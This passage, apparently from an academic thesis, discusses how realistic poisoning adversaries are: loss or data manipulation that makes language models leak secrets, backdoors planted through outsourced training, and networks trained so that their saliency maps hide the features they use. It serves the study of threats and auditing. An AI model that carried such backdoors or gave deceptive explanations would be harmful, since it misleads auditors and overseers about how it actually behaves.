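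In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) also question whether adversaries who change the loss function are realistic. They study a privacy attack in which the adversary wants a language model to memorise and later reveal a secret, such as another person's identity number, that the adversary has never seen. The adversary changes the loss function in one version of the attack and only contributes training samples in another. The paper describes the first version as requiring "high (and potentially unrealistic) attacker access" outside federated learning.

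Al Mamun and colleagues extracted up to 100 per cent of the secrets from language models by changing the loss, and up to 86 per cent by altering data. They consider the second result more important because more people could be in a position to achieve it. For that result they used gradient alignment, as did the unstable attack on explanations in the 2024 master's thesis.

The success of Al Mamun and colleagues shows that altered data can sometimes replace control of the loss. It is weaker evidence that the same would work for saliency maps, because the researchers only had to make the model assign a low probability to certain texts. Ordinary training acts directly on those probabilities but not on saliency maps.

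Their doubt about access also applies more to their own scenario than to the X-ray supplier. Their adversary can change the loss function of a company's training run but cannot read the company's private data or obtain the finished weights. Few people would be in that position, since an employee who can edit the training code can often read the data it loads. A contractor who trains and delivers a classifier has full control by agreement. Seddik and Seddik treat outsourced training as one of the two standard settings for a backdoor, alongside an insider who corrupts part of the data.

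A stronger objection is that an adversary with so much power can usually do something easier, such as drawing false heatmaps or explaining a substitute model. This makes poisoned explanations unlikely wherever clients accept the explanations they are given. But the objection weakens as auditing improves. If regulators demanded the weights and ran their own explanation methods, these deceptions would stop working, and changing the model would become the easiest one left. The lack of cases so far may therefore partly reflect how little anyone has relied on independent explanations.

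Defenders of strong threat models can also point out that judgements about realism go out of date. Poisoning a web-scale dataset looked impractical until researchers worked out how much the expired domains would cost to buy. Large language models seemed to be protected by their size until Souly and colleagues counted poisoned documents instead of measuring their percentage of the training data. Seddik and Seddik warn that auditors can make the same mistake. An auditor who uses models with fixed features to estimate what an adversary needs will expect a more visible trigger than a modern network requires, and may set the audit budget too low.

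The best argument for considering such adversaries holds even if we can't predict what attackers will do. Suppose a hospital wants to treat a clean saliency map as proof that its classifier ignores lettering in the corner of an image. That works only if a classifier that uses the lettering could never produce such a map. Heo and colleagues trained networks whose maps pointed away from the regions the networks depended on. These counterexamples show that the hospital's inference is invalid, whether or not any supplier has ever built such a network for sale.

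This argument limits what the hospital may conclude from a map, but the hospital can't use it to decide how to spend its money, because the counterexample applies equally to a classifier from a contractor with a long record of honest deliveries and to one that an anonymous user uploaded last week. To decide which classifier should get a second reference model or an expensive retraining run, the hospital has to consider who had access, what they stood to gain and how often such people cheat. Nobody has yet measured how often they manipulate explanations.
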